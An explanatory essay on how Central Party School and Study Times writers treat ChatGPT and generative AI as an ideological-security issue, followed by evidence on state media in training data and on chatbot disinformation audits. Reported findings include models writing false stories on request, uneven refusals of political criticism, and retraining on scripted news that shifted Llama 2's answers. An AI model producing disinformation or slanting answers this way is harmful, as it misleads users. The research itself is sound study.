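# What Central Party School writers say about ChatGPT, generative AI and ideological security

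## What are the Central Party School and Study Times, and how much authority does their writing carry?

The Central Party School in Beijing is the Chinese Communist Party's highest school for training officials. Its scholars also research Party theory and advise the leadership, and the school publishes a newspaper, Study Times (Xuexi Shibao). Since 2023 the scholars and the newspaper have covered large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on such a model, in November 2022.

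Party School writers describe programs like ChatGPT as both a danger to the Party's control over ideas and a tool for spreading them. Few of their texts exist in English. Those that do are usually articles by one or two scholars, but readers can easily mistake them for government policy.

### The school and its president

The school's students are serving officials, including senior officials whose careers the central leadership manages directly, bureau chiefs, and the Party secretaries who run China's counties. Refresher courses for the senior groups last at least two months, and a course for rising younger officials lasts at least four. Party rules reserve at least 70 per cent of class hours for Party theory and "Party spirit" (roughly, loyalty and discipline). Each intake is small. The batch that finished on 5 June 2026 had 531 graduates, according to Caixin's *中央党校（国家行政学院）举行2026年春季学期第二批班次毕业典礼*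 (2026).

The Central Party School reaches many more people through the provincial, city and county schools below it, which numbered more than 3,000 in the mid-2010s. It guides the higher-level ones on courses and textbooks. *The political socialisation of cadres in party schools*, a field study of one county school, reports that nearly 90 per cent of all training takes place at the county level. Students at the school studied live on site for a month. They learn practical tips, such as wearing black rubber boots to a flood because mud shows up best on black, and they analyse in front of their classmates where their own Party spirit falls short.

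Cai Qi became president of the school in 2026. *Xi Jinping's 'chief of staff' Cai Qi takes Central Party School helm* (Ma, 2026) reported that the appointment became public on 5 June, when the state broadcaster CCTV covered the graduation ceremony. The decision may be a little older. Cai ranks fifth in the Party, sits on its innermost leadership body, the Politburo Standing Committee, and directs its general office. *Officials urged to deepen theoretical grounding, enhance performance of duties* (2026), a 29 August report by the state news agency Xinhua, is the latest source to confirm his title.

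The post has long gone to leaders of that rank. Mai, in *Why the new party academy role*, notes that Hu Jintao held it from 1993 to 2002 and Xi Jinping from 2007 to 2012, each while heir apparent. In July 2026 Cai told the heads of Party schools that their mission was to nurture talent and offer the Party policy advice, according to Xinhua's *Senior CPC official urges Party schools to break new ground* (2026). This is good evidence that the leadership cares about the school, but it doesn't show that Cai, or anyone else at that level, has read what a particular professor there publishes.

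### Study Times and the other outlets

Study Times first appeared in September 1999. It now comes out on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, according to Wikipedia's *Study Times*. In 2016, the paper's website listed its main readers as intellectuals and Party and government officials at every level. The same page carries Hsiung (2016), *传统文化是独特战略资源* ("Traditional culture is a unique strategic resource"), an excerpt from a book on Xi edited by an American scholar, which shows that the paper looks widely for authors.

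Study Times publishes articles by professors from the school, officials, and researchers from elsewhere. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese political texts, mentions two contributions in its *Original Source* note on the paper: an article on finance by Qu Qingshan, a leading Party theorist, and another by Xiang Haoyu, a think-tank researcher. Some bylines are pen names for institutions. CCAS, an Indian centre for research on China, identified "Xu Wenxiu", the byline on a Study Times piece about how young officials should measure themselves, as a pen name of the Party's Organization Department, which handles personnel.

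The school also publishes a scholarly journal, the *Journal of the Party School of the Central Committee of the C.P.C*, which Oriprobe's catalogue dates to 1997, and a magazine for officials whose title translates as China Party and Government Cadres Forum. Its professors also write for outlets that the school does not run. Red Flag (in full, Red Flag Manuscripts) belongs to the publisher of Qiushi, the Central Committee's theory journal, and People's Tribune belongs to People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. Central China Normal University sponsors Socialism Studies under the Ministry of Education, according to CSIS's *Original Source* note on the journal. The Lecturer's Network, a site that CSIS traces to the Beijing city Party committee, has also published Party School scholars. An article by a Party School professor is therefore not necessarily a Party School publication, and an article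 in Study Times may be by someone outside the school.

### What a signed article counts for

Laws and government regulations bind companies and citizens, while Party decisions and Party regulations bind Party members. A named body has to adopt a Party decision or regulation, as the Central Committee did with its 2021 resolution on the Party's history. A speech by the general secretary doesn't go through that procedure, but officials treat it as an instruction, and its phrases can become rules. In a December 2015 speech to a national conference on Party schools (*习近平在全国党校工作会议上的讲话*), Xi said the schools' fundamental principle was that they "bear the Party's surname", meaning that they belong to the Party and serve it. The phrase is now listed first among the principles in the Party's regulations for its schools.

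A signed commentary needs only an author to write it and an editor to accept it. For example, Tang Aijun, an associate professor in the Party School's department of Marxism, published an essay on ideological security in *Socialism Studies* in May 2019, which appears in English in CSIS's *Ideological Security as National Security*. Tang writes that China has a general national security strategy but no strategy document for ideology, and proposes one. On this point, the essay is a proposal rather than a report of settled policy.

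An article in Study Times does not necessarily state Party policy, though foreign readers have sometimes assumed it does. In 2005 a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body outside the school, wrote in Study Times about press supervision, and the People's Daily website reprinted the piece. CECC's *CASS Scholar* (2005), from the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, concluded that the article could fairly stand for the views of the Communist Party. Its publication and reprinting show only that two sets of editors found it acceptable. Plenty of acceptable opinions never become policy, and they can conflict with one another. Around 2013 observers were talking of "one party, two publications", because a Central Party School publication and another leading Party journal had published conflicting views on ideology. Both answered to the Central Committee,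 according to South China Morning Post's *Party organ's lurch left may say little of Xi's plans*.

Such writing can be more than private opinion. Huang Xianghuai, a senior researcher at the school, wrote an essay on "ideological work" some time after the Party congress of October 2017. Blanchette, in *Strengthening the CCP's "Ideological Work"*, introduces it as a direct statement of messages that senior leaders want lower officials to hear. The text supports this reading, because Huang's warning that the disintegration of a regime often begins "in the realm of ideas" appears nearly word for word in Tang's essay, which attributes it to Xi. A signed article often combines quotations from leaders and official documents, which carry the authority of their originals, with a diagnosis and proposals that the author builds on them, which carry only the author's authority.

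### Ideological security before ChatGPT

Ideological security is the Party's term for protecting its official beliefs, and so its rule, from rival ideas. Tang defines it, in wording adapted from China's National Security Law, as the dominant ideology being "relatively secure and free from internal and external threats" and the state being able to keep it so. For Tang, the ideology is secure only if most people identify with it, the rulers control the institutions that spread it, and it does its job, which includes uniting society and guiding other currents of thought. Tang says that judging ideas true or false is not enough to settle the matter, which means that even an accurate statement can be a threat.

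Tang argues that the main external threat is the West, which promotes "universal values" in order to weaken and finally overthrow Party rule. The essay describes three traps. Neoliberal economics presents private property and free markets as freedom itself, and so undermines public ownership. Western theories reduce democracy to competitive elections, which makes China undemocratic by definition. The doctrine that human rights stand above sovereignty provides a justification for interference. All three concern vocabulary, which leads Tang to what Chinese officials call discourse power, the ability to set the terms in which the world discusses a subject. Tang complains that China lacks a full vocabulary for explaining its own path, so others describe it with words like "authoritarianism".

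Tang offers little support for the claim of a deliberate campaign, mostly statements by Xi. The essay's own account of threats inside China also somewhat weakens the claim. Tang blames these threats on the market economy, which has divided people's interests, diversified their opinions and encouraged money worship, all of which would have happened without a foreign plot. Tang proposes criticising universal values, building up the core socialist values (the Party's official list of twelve) and setting up an early-warning system. Officials would track indicators such as trust in the Party's governance, political rumours and "radical comments", and act on any warning signs.

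Huang's essay, which CSIS published in English as *Emphasizing and Strengthening the Party's Ideological Work*, makes a similar argument from ideological weakness. Huang borrows an image from Yang Guangbin, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, who compares national power to a table whose ideological leg is shorter than its economic, military and political legs.

Huang's cautionary example is the Soviet Union, which links the argument to the campaign against "historical nihilism", the Party's name for accounts of the past that undercut its own. Xi said soon after taking office that the wholesale rejection of Soviet history, of Lenin and of Stalin had confused people's minds and left the Soviet party's organisations useless. A confidential Central Committee circular of 2013, known as Document No. 9, listed historical nihilism among the dangers to Party rule. *Battling Nihilism*, a 2025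 China Brief survey of Party writing on the subject, finds a common theory of collapse in which isolated doubts spread into mainstream society until enough people reject the whole system. Study Times also carried a warning in 2015 that young people and young Party members were especially vulnerable because their views were not yet settled, and another in 2021 that small deviations in thought could eventually endanger the revolution.

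The campaign against historical nihilism targeted two editors of a liberal history journal, among others. In 2013 they questioned the official story that five soldiers leapt from Langya Mountain rather than surrender to the Japanese. They lost the resulting lawsuits and then their jobs. In 2021 China made it a crime to slander heroes and martyrs. By 2022 Party writers were declaring historical nihilism discredited, though, as China Brief shows, they soon began warning of a related danger, "cultural nihilism".

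The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, handled much of the enforcement. It writes rules for online services, penalises platforms that break them and orders content removed. It is both a government agency and the office of a Party commission on cyberspace, so the same staff handle internet regulation and the Party's control of ideas online. In April 2021 it announced a hotline for reporting historical nihilism. Two years later it led the drafting of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Its rules bind companies, unlike anything published in Study Times. Cai Qi may link the leadership of the school and the regulator, since the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, well before his appointment to the school that he was also China's new "internet tsar".

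The Party School's interest in technology predates ChatGPT. Tang lists the "platforms" and "vehicles" that spread ideas as possible threats, separate from the ideas themselves. Gao's earlier Study Times article, *The opportunities and challenges of new media for the Party*, treats the internet largely as something for the Party to use. Its examples include leaders who talk with web users online and a study platform that Guangdong province's propaganda office launched with a mobile phone company.

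### How values get into a language model

A regulator can find the people who write for a website or a newspaper, but nobody wrote the sentences a language model produces, so any claim that they lean one way or another needs explaining.

The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In the first stage of training, it processes an enormous collection of text, the training data, which Chinese writers often call the corpus. At each point the model predicts the next token, and the training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Mathematically, training reduces the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. That average is lowest when the model's probabilities match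 the frequencies in the text.

At this stage, the frequency of phrases in the corpus can lead the model to favour an opinion that nobody typed in. Suppose the corpus has 1,000 sentences beginning "China's political system is", of which 700 continue with "authoritarian" and 300 with "a socialist democracy". Other things being equal, training pushes the model towards a probability of about 70 per cent for the first ending and 30 per cent for the second. Training doesn't check which description is right. Whoever selects the corpus therefore has some control over which words the model is likely to produce, which is close to what Tang meant by discourse power.

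In the second stage, the developer adjusts the model's behaviour. Staff write examples of good answers and train the model to imitate them. People or other models then compare alternative answers to the same question, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The developer can teach the model to refuse certain requests, present several sides of a dispute, or keep to a government's wording. This stage uses far less text than the first and does not erase what the model learned there, so an answer can show traces of both. Many companies also add separate filters, which block some questions and answers without changing the model.

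Values can thus enter through the training data and again through the developer's adjustments. In the case of ChatGPT, an American company controls both.

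## What have Party School writers said about ChatGPT and later models?

Tang Aijun's *论新时代意识形态安全* ("On ideological security in the new era"), published in September 2022, lists four sources of danger: the growing variety of opinion, the market's pursuit of profit, infiltration and containment by hostile forces, and new media and technology. Tang was by then a full professor at the Party School and deputy director of its institute for research on ideology. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. It fitted the last two categories, since it came from the United States and was a new technology.

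### First reactions, 2023 and 2024

Chinese state media soon treated ChatGPT as a security issue. Williams wrote in *ChatCCP* (March 2023) that regulators had reportedly told domestic technology companies not to offer it to their users. Williams also quoted a warning in the state newspaper China Daily that AI could help Washington spread disinformation and manipulate global opinion. The known Study Times articles on the subject date from the second half of 2023 or later. The paper may well have printed some earlier, but none seems to have reached readers outside China.

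The earliest piece known abroad is by Li Chunyan. Jane Cai described it for the South China Morning Post in *Beijing must harness AI to boost China's image on the 'global stage'*. It appeared on a Friday, probably in January 2024. Cai does not give Li's post, so it is unclear whether Li works at the Party School.

Li writes about propaganda work abroad and argues that text from AI programs is gaining influence over public opinion, which will change which countries get heard. Li warns that foreign media, which are "good at leading international discourse", will use the technology sooner and better than Chinese media. Li therefore wants Chinese media to learn to use programs like ChatGPT, aim their material more precisely at foreign audiences and "tell China stories well", a stock phrase for presenting the country favourably. Li also thinks the programs can help officials recognise ideological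 issues.

Li is also concerned about the "value defects" of AI-generated content, and says editors and reporters should check their material more strictly to make up for them. The South China Morning Post also paraphrases Li as wanting officials to be "more cautious about censoring" such content, which could mean censoring less. Given the call for stricter checks, Li more likely means that officials should vet it more carefully.

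Li's remedy is to have a person review the model's output before the public sees it. That can work at a newspaper, where an editor reads each draft, but it can't work in the same way for a chatbot with millions of users, because nobody reads each answer before the user does.

The title of a 2024 article by Li Gang and Li Zhenzhen, in issue 7 of the journal Lilun Shiye, is much closer to Tang's concerns. It translates roughly as "Ideological security in the intelligence revolution, and some suggested countermeasures". Liu Weibing, an associate professor of Marxism at Fudan University in Shanghai, cites the article in *人工智能会生成意识形态吗？* ("Will artificial intelligence generate ideology?", 2025). Liu complains that this literature assumes that AI produces ideology when it ought to show that it does. The citation doesn't establish that either author or the journal has a tie to the Party School, so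 the article is weak evidence of what the school's scholars think.

### The wider worries of 2025

Li Shenglong is a professor in the Party School's economics department and a distinguished professor at Huaqiao University's School of Marxism. Li's *Building an Artificial Intelligence Governance System with Chinese Characteristics* came out in issue 12 of Red Flag for 2025. Colville dates it to 28 June in *_China_Chatbot_24* (2025), a newsletter on Chinese AI.

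Li Shenglong warns that AI changes faster than the law. In Li's examples, an automated system makes a wrong decision and nobody can say who is liable, an algorithm repeats a social prejudice and makes it worse, or a company misuses personal data and loses its users' trust. Legislators respond late each time, which Li calls "technology leading, governance lagging". Li also briefly mentions the risk that AI could slip out of control and turn on humanity, but doesn't mention Western values.

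Most of Li's proposals would be familiar to EU regulators. Li wants laws written specifically for AI, with rules on transparency and liability, and better coordination between ministries, local governments and companies. Regulators should publish regular guidance on security risks, and developers should submit to ethical review and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Li also wants the state to fund work on high-end chips and foundational software so that China depends less on foreign technology. Finally, Li wants China to help write international rules and expects this to increase the country's discourse power.

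Colville counted the phrase "AI governance system with Chinese characteristics" fourteen times in the article. Some Chinese academics had already used a looser version with the particle 的 in the middle. Without the particle, the phrase has the compact form of an official slogan. Colville thinks the article deserves attention because of where its author works and who published it, but finds little new in it beyond the slogan. That seems right, because Li builds the text around half a dozen quotations from Xi, the first from a Politburo study session on AI on 25 April 2025, and at the time the slogan had not appeared in any government account of a meeting.

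Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student in the school's department of politics and law, has concerns even further from Tang's. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From two-stage control to four-stage avoidance", 2025), Weng asks how to prevent an AI "Chernobyl". Weng argues that existing research studies how an accident unfolds and what damage it does, but neglects who caused it and what it leaves to later generations. Weng proposes transparent algorithms and data flows so that investigators can trace responsibility, along with safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. Weng also proposes measures to keep burdens such as energy use and "ethical debt" from passing to the next generation. People at the Party School also worry about AI much as a safety engineer anywhere might, but foreign coverage of Study Times rarely shows this.

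### Zhao Weidong and the Politburo session of November 2025

The fear of the West appeared again in a front-page article by Zhao Weidong in the school's newspaper, Study Times, on 28 November 2025. Zhao is a propaganda official, not a Party School scholar, and runs the day-to-day work of the propaganda department of Beijing's municipal Party committee as its deputy head.

Zhao (2025) argues that generative AI is changing how people produce culture and how it spreads, as printing, broadcasting and the internet did before it. A country with better information technology can therefore spread its culture further. Zhao says the West has this advantage and is using it, and calls this "a real threat to our country's cultural security". Zhao is just as worried that Chinese cultural institutions will lose their audience if they adapt too late, whatever the West does.

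Zhao recommends adopting the technology fast and keeping it under the Party's leadership. In *Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems* (2025), Grey quotes Zhao asking the authorities to "strengthen value guidance over algorithms", so that technology helps spread core socialist values and "positive energy", the Party's term for uplifting and supportive content. In 2019, before ChatGPT was released, Xi told Politburo members to "harness algorithms with [the party's] mainstream values", in the South China Morning Post's translation. Zhao is applying an existing instruction to a new technology, so on this point the article carries more weight than Zhao's rank would give it.

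Grey writes that Zhao's article came out shortly after a Politburo study session on the internet and set out the ideological framework for it. That order is wrong. The front page carrying Zhao's article is dated 28 November, the Politburo met that afternoon, and Xinhua published its account on the 29th, so Zhao can't have been explaining what Xi said there. The article refers to the Central Committee's Fourth Plenum of the previous month, which set the goal of making China a "cultural powerhouse" by 2035. Zhao or the editors may have known what the Politburo was about to discuss, but that is a guess.

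Xi and Zhao share a vocabulary, but Xi's remarks also had a different target. They concern disorder at home, while Zhao has in mind a contest between China and the West. According to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), Xi's subject was "online ecosystem governance", which in practice means control over what circulates on the Chinese internet. He said that conditions were improving overall, and asked officials to push platforms, individual account holders and the agencies that manage influencers to spread positive energy. Grey quotes a harsher line, in which Xi says that "internet chaos pollutes social morals" and calls for a crackdown on the businesses behind it.

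Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the session's record in English, concludes that Xi seems to think AI helps the Party control the internet more than it threatens that control. The expert who briefed the Politburo was Shi Jianzhong, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, so there is no sign from the session that the Party School had shaped the leadership's thinking on the subject.

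### A more hopeful article in 2026

On 25 May 2026 Study Times published a front-page article by Zhang Donggang, the Party secretary of Renmin University. *Constructing China's Autonomous Knowledge System in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2026) takes up Tang's 2019 concern that China lacks its own vocabulary for explaining itself. An "autonomous knowledge system" would be a social science with Chinese concepts and theories. Zhang says it needs "signature concepts" because without them Chinese scholarship will have little influence at home or abroad.

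Tang saw new technology as a danger to Chinese ideas, while Zhang expects it to help produce and spread them. Zhang says AI programs can search large bodies of research for questions worth asking, translate Chinese work and deliver it to the readers most likely to want it. The dangers Zhang names are mostly academic. Researchers may rely on algorithms and stop thinking for themselves, generated text may crowd out original work, and well-equipped institutions may pull further ahead of the rest. Zhang wants philosophy and the social sciences, in turn, to guide AI's development.

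Introvigne, a critic of Beijing's policies on religion, reads much more into the article. In *Magnifica Humanitas and Xi Jinping's Thought on AI*, Introvigne argues that a long theoretical essay in Study Times always means that the Party is setting a line for officials and academics to follow. The article's front-page placement and Zhang's rank give it some weight, but it is still a signed article.

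### The argument, step by step

These writers draw on a common argument that starts with foreign training data and concludes that Chinese control is needed. The full argument has to be assembled from several writers, and many parts of it come from scholars at ordinary universities.

Liu's account begins with the training data. Liu argues that this data is never neutral, because the people who choose, sort and label it bring their own ideology to each task. Wang, who works at a school of Marxism in Shaanxi province, gives a similar account in *ChatGPT等生成式人工智能诱发意识形态风险的机制、逻辑与治理* (2024). In Wang's view, the ideological risk originates in the data, the algorithms make it worse, and the models release it to the public. By this reasoning, Western companies' models absorb Western values because the companies select the training data.

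The values then appear in the answers. Li Chunyan assumes this in the phrase "value defects", but Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, in *A Reshaped World?*, better explain why a chatbot should worry a government more than a foreign newspaper does. They wrote when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. The essay's English introduction says both are at Huaqiao University, but CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI* lists only Yao there, as a master's student, and Huang as a professor of journalism at the Central University for Nationalities.

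Huang and Yao divide a country's power into technical power, institutional power and discursive power, which is much the same as discourse power. They argue that with ChatGPT, discursive power goes to whoever can set the algorithms and so influence what goes into the model and which answers it tends to give. They expect the resulting "ideological penetration" to be harder to notice than in any earlier contest between states. This is plausible, because a chatbot's answer comes in reply to the user's own question and has no visible author, while readers of a foreign newspaper know whose it is.

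Their account of the technology is less reliable. They write that ChatGPT corrects its mistakes when users point them out, and records the corrections. ChatGPT can change its answer within a conversation, but that doesn't change the underlying model. The developer decides what to train later versions on. This strengthens their case, because it leaves even more of the power with the company.

Other scholars outside the Party School make the same claim about values more forcefully. *Research on the Issues of Infiltration of Values in Natural Language Processing*, by Li, Huang and Gu (2024) of China's National University of Defense Technology, lists four ways values can seep in through ChatGPT, including the data that people feed to the model and the program's tendency to show weakness. *Research on the Construction of ChatGPT's Discourse Concerning China*, an analysis of the program's answers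 on Chinese politics, calls ChatGPT an agent of Western ideology.

The third step concerns disinformation. A program that writes fluent text at almost no cost lets governments and others mass-produce false stories, a concern China Daily raised in 2023. *Application, Challenges and Strategies of ChatGPT in Ideological and Political Education*, a 2024 article on university teaching, warns that the United States and other Western countries may use ChatGPT for hostile propaganda aimed at Chinese students. Yang Xiaotong of Zhejiang University also raises the risk of faked images and recordings in *生成式人工智能的意识形态隐喻及其具象化风险应对* ("The ideological metaphors of generative AI and responses to the risks they give rise to", 2025).

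This step doesn't depend on the previous one. A model with no political leaning could still write a false story on request, and so could a Chinese model. Fear of disinformation is a much stronger reason to police how people use models than to insist that the models be Chinese.

Writers in Party outlets contribute most to the next step in the argument, which is dependence on foreign technology. Zhao says the West's lead in information technology spreads its culture around the world. Li Shenglong fears for China's "technological sovereignty" and mentions technological blockades. A country that relies on foreign models has to accept the values a foreign company has put into them, and the company or its government can cut off the supply.

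These writers conclude that China needs models under its own control. Li Shenglong quotes Xi's demand that key AI technologies be "held firmly in our own hands", and the article on university teaching calls for AI products with Chinese intellectual property and a Chinese "discourse system". Liu's theoretical argument is that AI doesn't generate ideology by itself; people do, through how they use it. Liu therefore holds that a company that trains a model for profit will spread ideas that serve profit, while a model trained under the Party's leadership will serve the public.

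Liu writes that algorithms governed in this way will "necessarily" match what the great majority of people need. I find this the weakest part of the argument because it is true only by definition.

 If Party leadership guarantees that a model serves the public, no evidence could ever show that a particular model had failed to.

Chinese control also doesn't change the first step unless it extends to the data. If a company in Beijing trained a model on the same text as a company in California, the model would have much the same leanings, even if it ran on Chinese chips. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, points out that many Chinese models have learned from Western data. It also reports that a professor from the Chinese Academy of Engineering lectured the standing committee of China's legislature on the risk of Western values in AI-generated content, so lawmakers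 have heard this concern from outside the Party School.

### Threat or opportunity?

These writers disagree most about how eagerly China should use the technology. Tang's 2022 article treats it as a source of danger, and the defence-university researchers mainly want to stop unwanted values from spreading. Li Chunyan, Zhao and Zhang all want Chinese institutions to use AI more, and Zhao considers even slow progress a retreat. Their jobs may partly explain the disagreement, at least for Zhao, whose department has to win an audience and can't do so by keeping new tools out.

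Some of the recommendations are in tension. Li Chunyan wants Chinese media to make better use of "applications like ChatGPT". If that includes ChatGPT, the advice would deepen the reliance on foreign technology that Li Shenglong wants to reduce. Li Shenglong calls for independence from foreign technology, but in the same article he also asks for more technical exchange with the world's leading AI companies, many of them American. Yang puts more hope in cooperation between countries and in removing bias from data than in national control.

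They also assign the work to different people. Li Chunyan relies on editors, Li Shenglong on legislators and ministries, and Zhang on university scholars. An editor can correct a biased article without changing the model that drafted it, while Zhao's "value guidance" has to be applied to the algorithms.

Liu's claim that ideology comes from the people who use AI shows how a writer can hold both attitudes at once. If Western values come from whoever selects the data and trains the model, the Party can adopt the technology and put its own values in. Keeping it out of China would be the safe course if those values were part of the technology itself.

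## Are the fears borne out, and do Chinese-made models answer them?

Party School writers mostly assume that ChatGPT carries Western values. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology tried to check this in 2023 by testing the model in Chinese. *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, an August 2026 New York Times article by Pierson and Wang, describes the results. ChatGPT called the basketball player Yao Ming the first Chinese woman to play professionally in the United States and confused the classic novels *Journey to the West* and *Dream of the Red Chamber*. The researchers also found a great deal of "biased commentary about China" and noted that ChatGPT "would not evade or refuse to answer political questions about China".

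The factual mistakes suggest that ChatGPT was trained on too little Chinese text. The charge of bias is harder to judge because it depends on what the researchers considered a neutral answer, and for some questions they apparently wanted ChatGPT not to answer. OpenAI has updated ChatGPT many times since, so the test now mainly shows what worried Chinese researchers in 2023.

### Chinese state media in American models

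Waight, Yang and colleagues provide much stronger evidence in *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026. They ran six studies to test whether a government's control of its own media affects models it doesn't regulate.

American companies keep their training data secret, so the team began with CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's doctrine, and about 530,000 newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts. They counted how often each run of five consecutive words appeared in each document. The overlap between two documents with lists of counts **a** and **b** is **a·b** / (|**a**||**b**|), which is 0 when they share no five-word run and 1 when they are identical. The team treated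 an overlap of 0.2 or more as a match.

About 3.1 million documents (1.64 per cent) matched, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a company couldn't remove most of this text by excluding those sites.

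In the second study, the team looked for signs that commercial models had learned from the same material. They took 20-word phrases typical of state media and gave the first ten words of each to five OpenAI and Anthropic models. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases correctly, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

The next experiment used Llama 2, which its American developer, Meta, lets anyone download and retrain. After extra training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model gave the answer that it is, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democracy.

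For the fourth study, the team put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants then compared unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance. With another model as the judge, the figure was 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus. A fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

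The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, the models tended to describe the government more favourably in that language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or a slight one in the other direction.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is conclusive. Ordinary Chinese writing may be more favorable to China than English writing is, and random Chinese web text did shift Llama 2 in the same direction. But scripted news shifted it further than other state-controlled articles on the same topics and dates did, which language alone doesn't explain. The commercial models are now old, though the team replicated three of the studies on the newest ones available at publication.

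These results support the Party School argument's premise that training data carries political values into a model, but they offer much less support for the rest of it. American companies did choose the data, as Liu Weibing's argument requires. However, Chinese propaganda officials had written some of it, and that material made the models friendlier to Beijing in Chinese.

An answer in Chinese can be more favourable to the Party than the English version and still criticise it, so officials may object to both. The fear is also better founded for answers in English, the language of many of the foreign readers Li Chunyan wants Chinese media to reach. Still, the Party has gained some influence over American models without any say in their training, by publishing large amounts of free, repetitive text and censoring the alternatives. That weakens the case that only a Chinese-controlled model can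 convey Chinese views.

American models can also be reluctant to criticise Beijing. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reports a test by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions. The ten models tested, nine of them American, refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism involving countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent of those involving freer ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Other models, including Grok 4 Fast, refused none of the requests.

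### False stories

The fear of disinformation had good evidence behind it in 2023. In January, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ChatGPT to write 100 false stories, and it produced 80 (Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi, 2023, *The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader*). Two months later the same team gave the requests to GPT-4, which produced all 100 with fewer disclaimers, 23 against 51 (Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster, 2023, *Despite OpenAI's Promises, the Company's New AI Tool Produces Misinformation More Frequently*). The team used leading prompts and sometimes tried several times, so the figures show what a propagandist could get rather than what an ordinary user would see.

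A smaller NewsGuard test that April is harder to reconcile with the Party School argument. Wang (2023), in *ChatGPT-3.5 Generates More Disinformation in Chinese than in English*, asked ChatGPT for seven false news stories about China, including one claiming that the United States staged the 2019 Hong Kong protests and another denying that Uyghurs had been detained in Xinjiang. ChatGPT refused six in English but wrote all seven in Chinese. The sample is very small, but the examples favoured Beijing.

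Later audits mostly test whether chatbots repeat false claims when asked about the news. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the leading chatbots did so 18 per cent of the time in August 2024 and 35 per cent a year later. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate at a little over 28 per cent in January 2026. That audit used only ten claims, so some of the change may be due to chance.

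NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) focused on false stories spread by China, Russia and Iran. In July 2026, six American chatbots with web access answered 30 questions in English and debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. They left it unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. Results in other languages may be worse. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) found that ten leading chatbots failed more than half the time in Russian and in Chinese, although non-answers counted as failures.

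Chatbots have become fairly good at answering questions about propaganda, but many will still write it. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, took claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states, leaving out any that a fact-check had rated true. They asked 17 models, in English, to turn the claims into social media posts. The share of responses that restated or strengthened the claim ranged from 9 per cent (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 91 per cent (Ministral 14B, from the French company Mistral).

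Party writers fear Western campaigns against China, but the benchmark contains none. It includes two comparison sets, one of harmless political facts and one of 50 well-documented claims critical of China, such as the violent suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The table gives the percentage of responses in which a model wrote a post that kept or strengthened the claim.

| Model | Made in | State campaigns' claims | Harmless facts | Facts critical of China |
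|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | US | 13 | 70 | 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 44 | 95 | 77 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 25 | 88 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 62 | 96 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 67 | 96 | 18 |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 76 | 99 | 92 |

The two American models usually write the posts critical of China. A Western reader would call this accuracy, but Tang Aijun, who holds that an idea can be a threat even if it is true, would see it as confirming the danger. Three of the four Chinese models mostly avoid such posts. Yet both DeepSeek models wrote posts for state campaigns more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so propagandists can still use them despite political control. GLM 5.2, the fourth Chinese model, wrote nearly everything, which shows that a Chinese model can still offer the Party little protection.

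### Official chatbots and Chinese data

Some official bodies have built their own tools. People's Daily has Easy Write, which helps officials draft documents, and the Cyberspace Administration has a chatbot trained on Xi Jinping Thought, Xi's official doctrine. Neither appears in the tests described here. A narrow collection of approved texts gives the developer close control over wording but is far too small to teach a model to write fluently, so tools like these also depend on a model trained on a much larger and more varied corpus.

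China is also trying to supply that corpus. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has released WanJuan ("ten thousand scrolls"), a group of datasets on subjects from law and medicine to history and current events. According to Pierson and Wang, its makers designed it to fit "mainstream Chinese values", and there are versions in Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese. Anyone can download it. Chinese state media has already influenced American models, apparently by accident, and China could influence foreign models deliberately if their developers train on WanJuan.

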